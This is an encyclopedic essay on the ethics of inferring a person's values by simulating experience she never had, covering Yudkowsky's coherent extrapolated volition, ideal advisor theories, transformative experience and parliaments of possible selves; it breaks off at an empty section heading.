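# The ethics of inferring a person's values by simulating counterfactual experience

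## What it means to extrapolate a person's values

To extrapolate a person's values is to work out what she would want if she knew more, had lived through more, or had thought for longer. People often do this for one another in small ways. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to define what is good for someone, and since 2004 some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed it as a way to decide what a very powerful AI should do. In the ambitious versions, someone builds a model of the person, simulates years of experience she never had, and treats the model's final opinion as a guide to her values. Any such procedure raises the questions of whether the person has consented to it, whether the simulation wrongs anyone inside it, and whether the process discovers values she already has or produces new ones.

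### Fred and the two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a design essay on what a safe superintelligent AI should aim at, starts from the example of a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in the sense Yudkowsky calls "volition", he wants box B. A friend who knows where the diamond is could tell him, open both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Giving Fred the empty box because he asked for it would not help him.

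In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gives four accounts of what goes wrong if Fred gets A: he will be disappointed; he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B; he wanted the box with the diamond, and "A" was only his guess at which box that was; and he would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was. Here all four accounts recommend giving him B, so it hardly matters which one a helper relies on. In harder cases their recommendations differ. Fred already wishes for the box with the diamond, and a friend can act on that wish without imagining a different Fred. But what Fred would have asked for is the choice of a Fred who does not exist, so a helper who relies on it has to justify what that Fred learned and in what order, and show that he is still Fred.

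Yudkowsky then turns Fred into a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what this Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. This Fred lacks far more than one fact. To answer, he would have to learn whole disciplines and new skills, resolve moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. This would take years, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs. Today's Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. But he still has some relevant wishes. He would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

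### The procedure, step by step

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should act on the wishes humanity would have if its members "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had also spent longer maturing in one another's company. The last condition brings other people into the simulated history. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but Yudkowsky describes the extrapolation one mind at a time, which makes its parts visible.

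The AI begins with knowledge of the person, which might be a complete readout of her brain state or an approximate model of her mind. It then applies what Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, a rule that turns this knowledge, together with whatever else the AI knows, into an account of what she wants. Whether the account reflects her volition depends on which changes the rule makes. For example, a rule that replaced her with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves would not reveal her volition, even if the result were called that.

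The case of the boxes illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" means thinking both longer and better. Yudkowsky's example is a person with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana who, after another week of thought, would see and prefer a simpler one. These two changes leave a person's aims intact, but making her more the person she wishes she were changes them. In his example of this, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the explanation is a rationalisation. It also shows that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would deepen over the years. If the hatred in the model of Fred is reduced, the resulting Fred rejects the murder in horror. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

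The conclusion that Fred's extrapolated values oppose the murder is easy to accept, partly because the murder would be wrong anyway. An outsider reached it by picking one of Fred's attitudes, weakening it, and counting what Fred would want given the rest. The justification for picking that attitude is supposed to be that Fred wishes to be rid of it. Yudkowsky makes this a general rule: the procedure must check whether Fred wants a desire to count before working out what his desires imply. His later article on the explanatory website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes the third change as greater reflectivity, meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. Someone who believes he campaigns against green shoes from pure goodness of heart might change his mind on seeing a printout of his emotions, full of bitterness toward the people who wear them.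 Yudkowsky concedes there that self-control leaves open which parts of a self ought to govern the others. Fred's case leaves it open too, because if he were proud of his hatred and ashamed of his scruples, the same rule would make his extrapolated self more determined to kill.

Question 1 in the essay's list of replies to readers is how anyone could extrapolate a person's values, and whether the plan is to look for trends in what people have wanted so far. Yudkowsky answers that he has in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. The aim is to approximate what would happen if someone upgraded a mind by inserting new knowledge, had the person sit down and think for a year, and then saw what her opinion was after growing up for fifty years. Although this describes most or all of a lifetime, Yudkowsky offers it as the definition of the target and does not require the AI to go through it.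 He expects many fine details only to add unpredictability or to cancel out across a whole population, and he wants the question framed so that estimating the answer is a matter of simple fact.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a 2012 essay by two pseudonymous writers on the forum LessWrong, lukeprog and crazy88, compares CEV with older philosophical theories. A long comment beneath it, evidently by Yudkowsky, uses chess to explain the same gap between defining a target and computing it. Telling a program to make "good moves" accomplishes nothing. Defining a good move as one that leads to a position which a computable test confirms as won is a real advance, even though no machine can search the whole tree, because the programmer now knows what to approximate. The fifty years likewise define what to approximate when extrapolating a person's wishes.

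The comment also sketches a calculation that needs much less computation. Suppose an AI watches a woman and builds a predictive model of how she makes decisions. She mistakes a glass of bleach for water, and an accurate model predicts that she will drink it. If the AI can separate, within the model, what she ultimately values from what she believes about the world, it can replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the decision again. The model then predicts that she would leave the glass alone. This calculation doesn't simulate years of experience or anything resembling a life. But it works only if the AI can separate her values from her beliefs, and the comment describes accurate models of human decisions as highly messy, which makes coherent values hard to extract from them.

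The last step, which is easy to miss, is to interpret the later opinion as a wish of the earlier person. What a woman thinks after fifty simulated years is first of all the opinion of the woman she has become. Yudkowsky's comment gives a reason not to automatically attribute it to her earlier self. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he does not want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. He leans toward asking how his current values judge the possible future experience, rather than adopting the desires it would create.

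In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky addresses the same worry by giving distant selves a strong power to forbid and a weak power to command. Suppose our unimaginably remote simulated descendants would very probably place huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we can grasp. That would be a fair reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake. If the result is too chaotic to interpret, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky reconsidered the exact weighting before he finished the essay and moved these rules out of the core procedure, so they are better evidence of the caution he wanted than of a settled design.

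### Notation

Let *p* be the original person, the woman whose values someone wants to infer. Let *h* be a simulated history, or world, meaning one course of experience and reasoning given to a model of *p*. E(*p*,*h*) is the evaluator, the version of *p* at the end of *h*. V(E(*p*,*h*)) is the evaluator's ranking of the options open to *p*.

Because the options are those "open to *p*", V has to rank them for someone who is in *p*'s position and knows only what *p* knows. Someone who wants to see a film, for example, has good reason to look up the session times. A fully informed version of her has no wish to look them up because, as lukeprog and crazy88 point out, she already knows them. If V recorded what the evaluator wanted for herself, the original person would not find out when the film starts if she followed it.

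The notation also shows that *p* alone does not determine the answer, because somebody chooses *h*. In CEV, that choice is supposed to depend on *p* as much as possible. *p*'s own idea of a better self determines some of the changes, and Yudkowsky insists that an extrapolation must start from "the foothills of your current self", not from somebody else's standard of wisdom.

### Spread, muddle and distance

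Yudkowsky introduces three measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong or become hard to use. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is the extent to which the result of extrapolation is unpredictable or varies between possible histories. A person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody knows or can compute. In symbols, V(E(*p*,*h*₁)) and V(E(*p*,*h*₂)) differ, and the facts about *p* give no reason to prefer *h*₁ to *h*₂.

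Muddle is contradiction within a person's extrapolated wishes. For example, a person is muddled about bananas if she would not want a banana if she got one, but would complain indignantly if she didn't get one. Better prediction would not resolve the contradiction, because an observer could foresee both reactions perfectly and still not know whether to give her the banana.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the original person, and it also depends on how firm the steps leading to that wish were. The extrapolated wish for box B is a short distance from Fred, who would agree with it as soon as he heard where the diamond was. Yudkowsky places giving up the murder of Steve at medium distance, where the wish would look obvious in retrospect, but only after long education and argument. At long distance, the person's present self can't understand the wish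 at all.

A result can have little spread and no muddle and still be very far from the person's current values, so low spread doesn't establish that extrapolation has discovered what the person values. Fifty years of competent indoctrination might bring every version of a person to the same clear and consistent opinion, but their agreement would be evidence about the indoctrination. Low spread shows that the chosen histories produce similar values, and we have to examine those histories to learn whether *p* was already developing in that direction.

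### The philosophical ancestors

The idea that better-informed preferences deserve special weight is much older than CEV. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (David Sobel, 2009), which defends such views, traces it to John Stuart Mill, who asked which of two options a person would prefer if she were fully acquainted with both and set moral considerations aside. Sobel looks beyond actual desires because he may have no desire for pineapple only because he has never tasted it, and eating some might still do him good.

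The later versions, which lukeprog and crazy88 set side by side, differ in what they add to the person. For Henry Sidgwick in 1874, a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course of action open to him. John Rawls in 1971 added deliberation, identifying a person's good with the plan she would settle on after careful reflection that included reviewing what it would be like to carry out each plan. The economist John Harsanyi in 1982 required that the person have all the relevant facts, reason with the greatest possible care, and be in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. For Peter Railton in 1986, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he contemplated his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. In Railton's version, the informed self advises someone less informed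 instead of choosing for itself, which resolves the difficulty about the film times. Connie Rosati gave such accounts their current name, ideal advisor theories.

All four descriptions give little detail about how the person gets her information. "Vividly informed" might mean that she reads an excellent description of a life or that she lives it, and none of the four mentions the burden on whoever lives it.

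### Defining value and finding it out

An ideal advisor theory normally explains what it is for something to be good for a person. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for how an AI could find out what people value. Sobel draws the same distinction between grounding and tracking. On a subjective account, desires of the right sort ground what is good for someone, meaning that a thing is good for her because she has such a desire for it. A method of discovery only needs to track what is good, as a watch tracks the time.

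The philosopher David Enoch uses the example of a watch to challenge informed-desire theories. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and there would be nothing to improve. Enoch therefore asks why anyone should correct a person's desires with information unless there is an independent truth for those desires to match. If there is such a truth, desires do not ground value. Sobel replies that information gives a person an accurate picture of what she is choosing. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best can cleanse her palate between flavours and vary their order, and nobody running the test needs to have a preferred answer in mind. These precautions make sure that she is responding to the ice cream, but her taste still determines the answer. The reply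 seems good for ice cream, but it is weaker when getting an accurate picture takes fifty years and changes the person.

According to lukeprog and crazy88, the two roles also have different standards of success. A definition of value must give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case, so a single odd case may refute it, while a method only needs to be accurate enough for its purpose. They class CEV as a method and conclude that some of the classic objections to ideal advisors may be weaker against it.

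Yudkowsky's position on the moral authority of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is complicated. On Arbital he pairs CEV with a theory of what moral words mean, in which someone who asks what is right is asking what she would want if she knew every fact, had considered every argument, and had complete self-knowledge and self-control. On this theory, an actual computation would estimate the result of a perfect extrapolation, and there would be no fact outside extrapolation to check it against. But his 2004 essay denies that a CEV has any moral authority, and he writes there that he would have no obligation to move his opinions toward its output. The two claims are compatible if the denial is about what a working machine concludes about humanity and the theory of meaning is about a perfect extrapolation of the speaker alone. Confusing the two would give the machine's estimate an authority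 that belongs, at most, to the perfect extrapolation.

In their essay, lukeprog and crazy88 also distinguish idealizing a person from extrapolating her. An idealized agent is a version of the person with certain perfections, such as logical omniscience or infinite speed of thought, however she came by them. An extrapolated agent is what the person would become after particular changes or experiences, and she need not be ideal in any respect. Only the extrapolated agent has a history, so the notation E(*p*,*h*) applies only to her, as do questions about what happened during *h* and to whom. Nobody has said, however, how to get from *p* to the idealized agent. In his comment, Yudkowsky doubts that either operation alone would be enough to turn a messy human being into coherent advice.

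### Who undergoes the experience

The phrase "what a person would want after" some experience doesn't specify what undergoes the experience, or what represents her when someone calculates its effect. It could be the person herself, a detailed copy of her, an abstract predictive model, or a stand-in built from her answers to questions. The ethical problems depend heavily on which it is.

The tasters in Sobel's ice-cream trial have the experience themselves, as would the subject of Yudkowsky's fifty-year description if someone carried it out literally. The subject can consent in the ordinary way, since she is a living person who can ask what will happen and can stop. Nobody else is involved who could be wronged. But she bears all of the risk, and she cannot go back to being the person who agreed. If the fifty years changed her values, there would be no unchanged version of her to say that the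 change was unwelcome.

If a detailed copy is simulated, the original woman's life goes on as before, and she can read the result. But if the copy is detailed enough to have experiences, someone lives through the fifty years who never agreed to them, or who remembers agreeing only because *p* did. This raises the question of what *p* may consent to on her copy's behalf, which does not arise for the taster.

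An abstract predictive model, like the one in the bleach example, is meant to predict a person's verdict without simulating the life that would lead her to it. If the model has no conscious experience, it cannot suffer, and the remaining questions are whether others may build such a model of the original person's mind without asking her, and what standing its output has when she disagrees. It is uncertain how abstract such a model can be. In the 2012 comment, the writer insists that the model should be abstract so that the AI does not inadvertently create people. But he admits that he has no good idea how a model without conscious experience could judge the value of conscious experiences, a problem he likens to modelling "things getting wet without modeling any water".

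The most modest stand-in is a program fitted to the woman's answers in interviews or questionnaires so that it replies as she would. Yudkowsky only hints at this approach in his essay, where he remarks that "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might be enough to predict some of what humanity wants. Such a program requires little access to her mind, and it is the least likely of the artificial subjects to be a person. It is also the most likely to invent responses, because her answers record what she thought on the day she gave them and may not settle how she would respond to experiences she was never asked about. She may also have agreed to answer questions without agreeing to let a program reach conclusions in her name.

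Arguments about extrapolation can switch between these cases. Someone might argue that extrapolation is accurate because it uses a detailed copy of the person, and that it causes no suffering because it uses an abstract model that experiences nothing. These claims describe two different procedures, so they can't be combined to defend either one.

### Where CEV stands now

Yudkowsky wrote in the 2004 essay itself that it had become obsolete within two days. He meant that he had confused CEV as a procedure for choosing a future with CEV as a description of a pleasant future, and he still uses the idea. On Arbital, he calls CEV the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if you are extremely confident that you can aim it, but unsuitable for a first attempt. In a 2023 note on the same page, he accepted an objection to one way of combining people's extrapolated wishes, and added that humans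 of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV, even given a long time to deliberate.

The most recent statement of his view is *Aligned to whom?*, an undated page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares. He and Soares still offer CEV as their "own stab" at the question of whose values an AI should serve. They would extrapolate the values of all living humans, mainly because that is the obvious group for disagreeing parties to settle on. They consider the subject a distraction for now, because nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal and they think the urgent task is to halt the race to superintelligence.

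LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last edited in April 2026, notes that people also often use "CEV" to mean what an idealized version of one person would want, without reference to building an AI. In the same month, habryka (2026) argued in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that much of what looks like evil values in a dictator comes from the pressure of keeping power. The same man, he argued, would probably want a world of flourishing people if he were secure, wiser and able to learn any fact he liked. He allowed that humans might diverge radically from one another as they reflect. Commenters objected that a taste for cruelty could survive any amount of reflection.

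In the comments on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply posted in May 2026, two people used the example of beer to debate whether extrapolation discovers a person's values. One imagined a person who dislikes beer and feels no social pressure to drink it. If she trains herself to enjoy it, she will be glad she did, and if she never does, she will miss nothing. He argued that both outcomes are stable and that only her history determines which one she reaches. The other answered that acquired tastes fade unless they deliver something of real value, and that a mind that reinterpreted its early lessons in light of later ones would not depend on the order in which it learned them. On his view, a long enough extrapolation discovers something, whereas on the first commenter's view, for some of a person's values there is nothing to discover until somebody has chosen *h*.

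## Whether a life has to be lived to be judged

A single fact is enough to correct many mistaken desires, such as the wish to drink from a glass that, unknown to the drinker, contains bleach. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives other examples. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the wish on learning that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. A philosopher who is tempted to become a lifeguard is less tempted when he hears that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. Neither has to watch the hanging or work as a lifeguard for his desire to change. Giving facts to a model of a person also takes little computation and need not subject anyone to the experience in question. Anyone who proposes to simulate experience therefore has to show that facts would not be enough.

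### Being told about a life and living it

An evaluator could learn in two ways about a life the original person has never led. In the report model, she is given information about it, such as statistics, diaries, medical findings and predictions of her own reactions, and then ranks that life against others. In the experiential model, she lives the life in simulation and ranks it afterwards. In the notation E(*p*,*h*), *h* consists of study and thought in the report model and of the life itself in the experiential model.

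Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, describes full information as comprehending one's possible lives "both intellectually and imaginatively". But people imagine new things largely by recombining what they have already felt. That is probably enough for someone who knows lemons and sugar to imagine lemonade, but much less obviously enough to imagine a religious vocation. Rosati's article, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), begins with harder choices of this sort, such as between a secular and a religious life, or between the arts and business. Rosati asks how anyone could compare the loves, hatreds, pleasures and pains she would have as the different people she would become.

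In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) concludes that defining a person's well-being by her fully informed preferences is unworkable. As lukeprog and crazy88 reconstruct it, part of his argument rests on the premises that nobody can evaluate certain lives without experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The first premise, if true, rules out the report model for those lives. The second, if true, creates a problem for the experiential model, which is why Sobel considers giving the evaluator amnesia between lives.

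The simplest reason to accept that some lives have to be lived to be judged is that descriptions cannot fully convey some experiences, such as the taste of pineapple to someone who has never tried it. A less obvious reason, which Sobel gives in a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), is that the limitations that full information removes help shape how people are able to value things. For example, a woman might spend a year writing her first novel without knowing whether anyone will publish it. Hope and dread are a large part of what that year is like. An evaluator who already knows the sales figures can read about the hope but cannot feel it, and learning more facts only takes the evaluator further from feeling it.

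Sobel's premise is that living a life teaches something that can't be learned any other way, and that a judgement made without this knowledge is too unreliable to use. The first claim is easy to grant for almost any life, since nobody knows exactly what it is like to be someone else. Most of the disagreement is about the second claim.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul developed the best-known recent account of transformative experiences in 2014. *Choosing to be changed*, an essay on the ethics of self-transformation, sets out her two main definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without that kind of experience. The standard illustration is Frank Jackson's Mary, who has spent her life in a black and white room and then sees red. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's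 point of view, including her preferences and perhaps the kind of person she is. Paul focuses on experiences that do both. Her examples include having a child, changing careers and becoming a vampire.

A person ordinarily might make a decision by imagining living through each possible outcome, valuing it according to what it would be like for her, and picking the option with the highest expected value. She cannot do this for a transformative experience because she doesn't know what it will be like or what preferences she will have afterward. Paul argues that she should instead ask whether she wants to find out. She can rationally have a child to discover who she will become, or rationally decline because she does not value that discovery. Paul calls this choosing for the sake of revelation.

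Knowing whether a person likes discoveries doesn't help much in extrapolating her other values. Simulating an experience looks more promising because it lets her judge the experience knowing what it is like, but it may also change her preferences. *Transformative Choices* (Chang 2015) retells Edna Ullmann-Margalit's example of a man who does not want to become the "boring type" who has children. He has a child anyway, becomes as boring as he had feared, is happy, and approves of his new preferences. His approval may be evidence that he used to be wrong about parenthood, or that parenthood produces people who approve of it. He gained new information and new standards together, so we can't tell from his verdict alone how much each contributed to it.

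### One decision under both models

Suppose Leila is thirty-four, has no children, and cannot decide whether to have one. She asks an AI to work out what she would want if she understood the choice.

Under the report model, the AI gives a model of Leila the facts about pregnancy, money, lost sleep and the likely effect on her career. It adds the testimony of a thousand mothers who resemble her in temperament and circumstances, and a prediction that she would very probably be glad she had the child. This informed Leila still doesn't know what it is like to love this child, so she has trouble deciding how much that love should count against the evenings and the work she would give up. She can't settle this from the mothers' gladness, because some of them may have discovered something valuable while others simply came to value what they had.

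Under the experiential model, the AI simulates ten years in which Leila raises a daughter. The evaluator is the simulated Leila at the end of those years, who knows exactly what the love is like. She remembers being childless at thirty-four, but she doesn't know what it would have been like at forty-four, after ten more years of work, travel and friendships. When she considers having no child, she thinks of losing her daughter, whereas the real Leila has no daughter to lose. She has also raised only one child, and might have judged differently after raising a sicker or angrier one. A second simulation could supply the childless decade, but then somebody would have to compare the two lives, and each evaluator has lived only one of them.

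So far the comparison has been about what motherhood would be like for Leila. She may have reasons for or against having a child that don't depend on what it would be like, and several replies to Paul start with those reasons.

### How much Leila can learn from other people

Chang doubts that parenthood is as hard to know about in advance as Paul claims. Raising a child draws on capacities Leila has already used. People's reactions to parenthood also fall within a known range, and many resemble experiences she has already had, for which Chang's examples are being in a family, having a pet and passing a kidney stone. Parents who are like Leila can also tell her how it was for them. None of this tells her exactly what motherhood would feel like, but Chang thinks it is enough for her to assign motherhood a rough value. On this account, an experience would be entirely unknowable to her in advance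 only if it consisted in using some basic capacity that no human had ever used.

Chang applies the same reasoning to Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years when an operation partially restored his sight in 1999. In her illustration, May might have given seeing a 50% chance of being thrilling, a 35% chance of being confusing and depressing, a 10% chance of being scary, and so on. He had been thrilled, depressed and scared before, so he could put a rough value on each possibility and calculate an expected value without knowing which one would come true.

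Paul accepts that people can know that being eaten by a shark would be horrible without experiencing it, but she concentrates on experiences where a person is unsure how she would respond. Chang replies that the novelty of an experience therefore can't be what prevents people from judging its value, since being eaten by a shark is as novel as any other experience. This seems right, and it also counts against Sobel's premise, because an outsider can tell that a life is terrible even if they will never know much of what it contains.

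The reply is less useful for close decisions. Chang points out that Leila can know that having a child is better than being skinned alive, but Leila wants to know whether it is better than a good life without children, and the rough values of those two lives may overlap. An AI could narrow the range by finding mothers more like her. It would still be relying on women whom motherhood had changed, and Chang acknowledges that their testimony may reflect that change.

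Chang describes a way to handle changing preferences without simulating a life. Leila can treat her probable future enthusiasm as one more fact and use her present preferences to decide how much it counts. If she is willing to take risks, the prospect of ecstasy may persuade her, but if she hates self-deception and expects to be miserable and deceive herself about it, the same prediction will put her off. Yudkowsky treats his imagined heroin addiction similarly. If the rough values of the two lives still overlap, the AI can report that the answer is uncertain.

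### Reasons that do not depend on how it feels

Chang also thinks that emphasizing experience misrepresents what these choices are about. Sight offered May greater intimacy with his wife and children and less dependence on others, and he could understand their value while he was blind. Similarly, whether to have a child is mainly a question of whether to bring someone into the world. If that is correct, a report can include most of what matters. But Chang regards these goods as objectively valuable, and a procedure for inferring Leila's own values can't assume she cares about them. Finding out whether she does requires knowledge of her as she is now, but not a simulated decade of motherhood.

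*Choosing to be changed* defends a related reply based on practical identity, its term for the values, commitments and social roles that a person endorses. Its main example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what the work would be like or how it would change her, but she values being a doctor and helping people in need, and that gives her a good reason to go. Similarly, someone who misses a football match to comfort a friend whose mother has died does so because that is what a good friend does, without comparing how the two evenings would feel.

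For Leila, this means asking whether she values family life and caring for people, or solitude, travel and sleeping late at weekends. One objection is that having a child might change the identity on which she is basing her decision. *Choosing to be changed* replies that this need not matter to someone who mainly wants her decision to express who she is now. That reply works for people who want this, but it is weaker when a person's idea of herself depends on ignorance of what she is deciding about. Leila may value "family life" only because she has seen it in films, and an extrapolation that accepted her self-image without examining it would preserve her mistake.

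Rosati objects that full-information theories cannot properly address what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that her ideals are themselves among her motivations. On that view, an AI can examine Leila's ideals along with everything else she wants, but it may still find that they conflict or give no answer. *Choosing to be changed* allows for this, and suggests that a taste for new experiences can settle the choice when a person's values support both options. It also describes a woman whose practical identity gives her no guidance because she wants to become a soldier purely to know what battle is like. A simulation might predict whether she would find the experience worthwhile, but it would not satisfy her curiosity, since only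 the simulated woman would know what battle was like.

Chang's own theory raises a deeper problem for simulation. She holds that some pairs of options are "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. A person can create a new reason to choose an option by committing herself to it, but only if her other reasons leave the options on a par. If motherhood and childlessness are on a par for Leila, a simulated Leila might commit herself to motherhood and so acquire a reason to be a mother. The real Leila has made no such commitment, so an AI that reported this reason as hers would be attributing to her a choice she has not made. A more accurate simulation wouldn't solve this problem.

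Parity is contested, and Chang notes that someone who rejects it could say instead that it is indeterminate which option is better. The simulation would still fail, because Leila would have no settled preference for it to detect.

### When experience would be worth simulating

Given these replies, Sobel's premise is true of some values at most. The case for simulating experience is strongest when the original person cares mainly about how something feels, neither she nor anyone like her has felt anything close to it, and a rough estimate doesn't settle the question. Information should be enough for cases like Loeb's, most choices about how to achieve an aim, comparisons between a good life and a dreadful one, and decisions that rest on commitments a person already understands.

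Even when someone has to experience something to judge it, a simulation may be unnecessary. Someone who wonders whether she would like pineapple can eat some. Simulation becomes attractive when the experience is dangerous, irreversible or unavailable. Parenthood is irreversible, but billions of people have been parents, so a simulation would mostly add detail to what Leila could learn from them. The drawback is that the evaluator's preferences would have changed during the simulation.

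No one can testify about experiences no human has had, such as a new sense or a life of five hundred years. A superintelligent AI might be able to offer people these things, so the argument for simulating experience is strongest for some of the choices that coherent extrapolated volition would have to settle. But those experiences might also change the evaluator more than parenthood would, and there would be no one who had lived through them to check whether the simulation was accurate.

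## One simulated world or many

Suppose Leila accepts that only experience would settle whether to have a child, and lets an AI simulate that experience for her. Somebody then has to decide how many lives to simulate, and whether one evaluator should judge them all.

The many worlds of an extrapolation are histories that somebody runs on a computer, and they would raise the same problems if there were only one physical reality. The phrase "many worlds" can mislead because it also names a view, held by some physicists, that when a quantum event has several possible outcomes, all of them happen, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky borrows this idea when he writes that different "Everett branches" (after the physicist Hugh Everett) of Fred the hunter-gatherer would not write identical code for an AI. He uses the branches only to illustrate how far one person's possible futures can diverge.

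### One history

The simplest method runs the model of *p* through a single history *h* and reads off a single ranking, V(E(*p*,*h*)). The obvious choice for *h* is the life Leila would most probably lead, though even that life is extremely improbable because any life contains so many accidents. If it had only 100 forks, and Leila had a 60% chance of taking the likelier path at each, her chance of doing so every time would be 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about one in fifteen billion trillion. The ranking from that life would deserve special weight only if the accidents made no difference to it, and nobody can find that out by simulating one life.

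Some forks also matter far more than others. Yudkowsky points out that uncertainty about what kind of person to become can carry over into hundreds or millions of later decisions. But personal growth can also reduce uncertainty. In his example, nobody can predict whether a man will live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of him would predictably move to Australia.

Even a single history contains more than one possible evaluator, because people change their minds over time. This is the basis of Sobel's "too many voices" objection to ideal advisor theories. A fully informed Leila of forty may disagree with a fully informed Leila of sixty, and anyone who defines her good by her informed preferences has to say which of them to believe. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, writing as lukeprog and crazy88, discuss the possible replies in their essay. Picking one moment in her life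 seems arbitrary. Her informed selves might all agree, but that is a substantial claim that needs defending. Combining their views requires comparing the strength of different selves' preferences, which is much like comparing the preferences of two different people. If Leila rates a quiet house at 8 out of 10 when she is forty and at 6 when she is sixty, she may care less about quiet, or she may have become stricter in her ratings.

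### Many lives and one judge

If some lives can only be judged from the inside, as Sobel argues, an evaluator may need to have lived all the lives she compares. In the simplest version, she lives Leila's possible lives one after another, keeps her memories, and ranks them all from first-hand knowledge. But only the first is a life Leila could have led, because the evaluator brings memories of earlier lives into every later one. If she raises a daughter and then lives the childless life, she spends it missing someone who, in that life, never existed. If she lives the childless life first, she comes to motherhood with decades of memories that no real mother of thirty-four has. Ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 different orders. Each order might produce a different ranking, and nothing about Leila makes any one order the right one.

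Sobel's amnesia model is meant to prevent this. The evaluator lives one life, forgets it, lives the next as if it were her first, and so on. After the last life she gets all her memories back and ranks the lives.

Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it. Suppose that in one life Leila is a nun for whom prayer is a conversation with God, and in another she is a contented atheist. When she later remembers both lives, she has to interpret them from whatever point of view she then has. If she no longer believes in God, she remembers the nun's prayers as talking to nobody. The nun did not experience them that way, and her life was simulated to learn how she experienced it.

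He also objects that the process might drive the evaluator mad. Requiring a sane evaluator may not help because, as lukeprog and crazy88 point out, perhaps anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for her would go mad, leaving no suitable evaluator. An engineer might be able to build a mind that could calmly hold the memories of a thousand lifetimes, but Leila doesn't have such a mind. The more the engineer changes the evaluator to keep her sane, the weaker her claim to be a version of Leila.

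On a computer, the amnesia model is very close to a model with many evaluators. To erase a life properly, the AI would have to restore the simulated Leila to her exact state before that life began, including her habits, moods and memories. Running the same starting state through ten histories in succession gives the same results as running ten copies side by side. Only the last step, merging the memories, needs a single evaluator. That step causes the shock of recollection, and it would also cause any madness from remembering too many lives.

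### A parliament of possible selves

The remaining arrangement leaves out the merger. Many versions of the person each live one life and produce one ranking, so somebody needs a way to combine the rankings.

For this, lukeprog and crazy88 adapt a proposal that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord made in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. In the original, each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, with more delegates for theories the person thinks more probable, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Many details are missing, and the LessWrong post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, which calls the model "under-specified", invited readers to help formalise it. In the adapted version, the delegates are possible selves of one person. Someone simulates Leila from various starting ages and along various paths, appoints some of the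 resulting versions to the parliament, and lets them vote and trade. A Leila who became a musician might care a lot about free evenings and very little about where she lives, while a Leila who nursed her father might care mainly about living near her family, so each can give way on the matter she cares less about.

The idea has since been extended to all of humanity. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* traces this extension to a 2016 Arbital entry, in which extrapolated delegates representing billions of people negotiate and vote on what the AI will do.

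The parliament addresses the "too many voices" objection with a procedure for combining the voices. Sobel's objections to the amnesia model don't apply, because nobody erases or restores memories. About the result, lukeprog and crazy88 claim only that they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. That seems right. They are less sure that the model escapes Sobel's remaining objection, that an evaluator used to a much better life might judge the original person better off dead.

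A commenter on the essay by lukeprog and crazy88 is more dismissive of the objection. The commenter notes that Yudkowsky had always planned to evaluate a spread of possibilities, and maintains that only the available computing power limits how many voices can be simulated and included. But Sobel's main worry was that nobody knows how to weigh voices that disagree, a problem that arises even with two.

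lukeprog and crazy88 concede that no member of the parliament has lived every life, so each may misjudge what the other lives are worth. They think this weakness might be fatal to a definition of value but tolerable in a method for finding out what someone values. It seems more serious than that, because the reason for simulating the lives was that some of them can only be judged from the inside. A member who has lived one life out of a thousand still votes on all of them, including the 999 she knows only from the outside.

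They also concede that the choice of members may decide the result. If most of Leila's possible lives would drive her insane, appointing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". The choice of members can also decide the result when all of them are sane.

### How the weights can decide the vote

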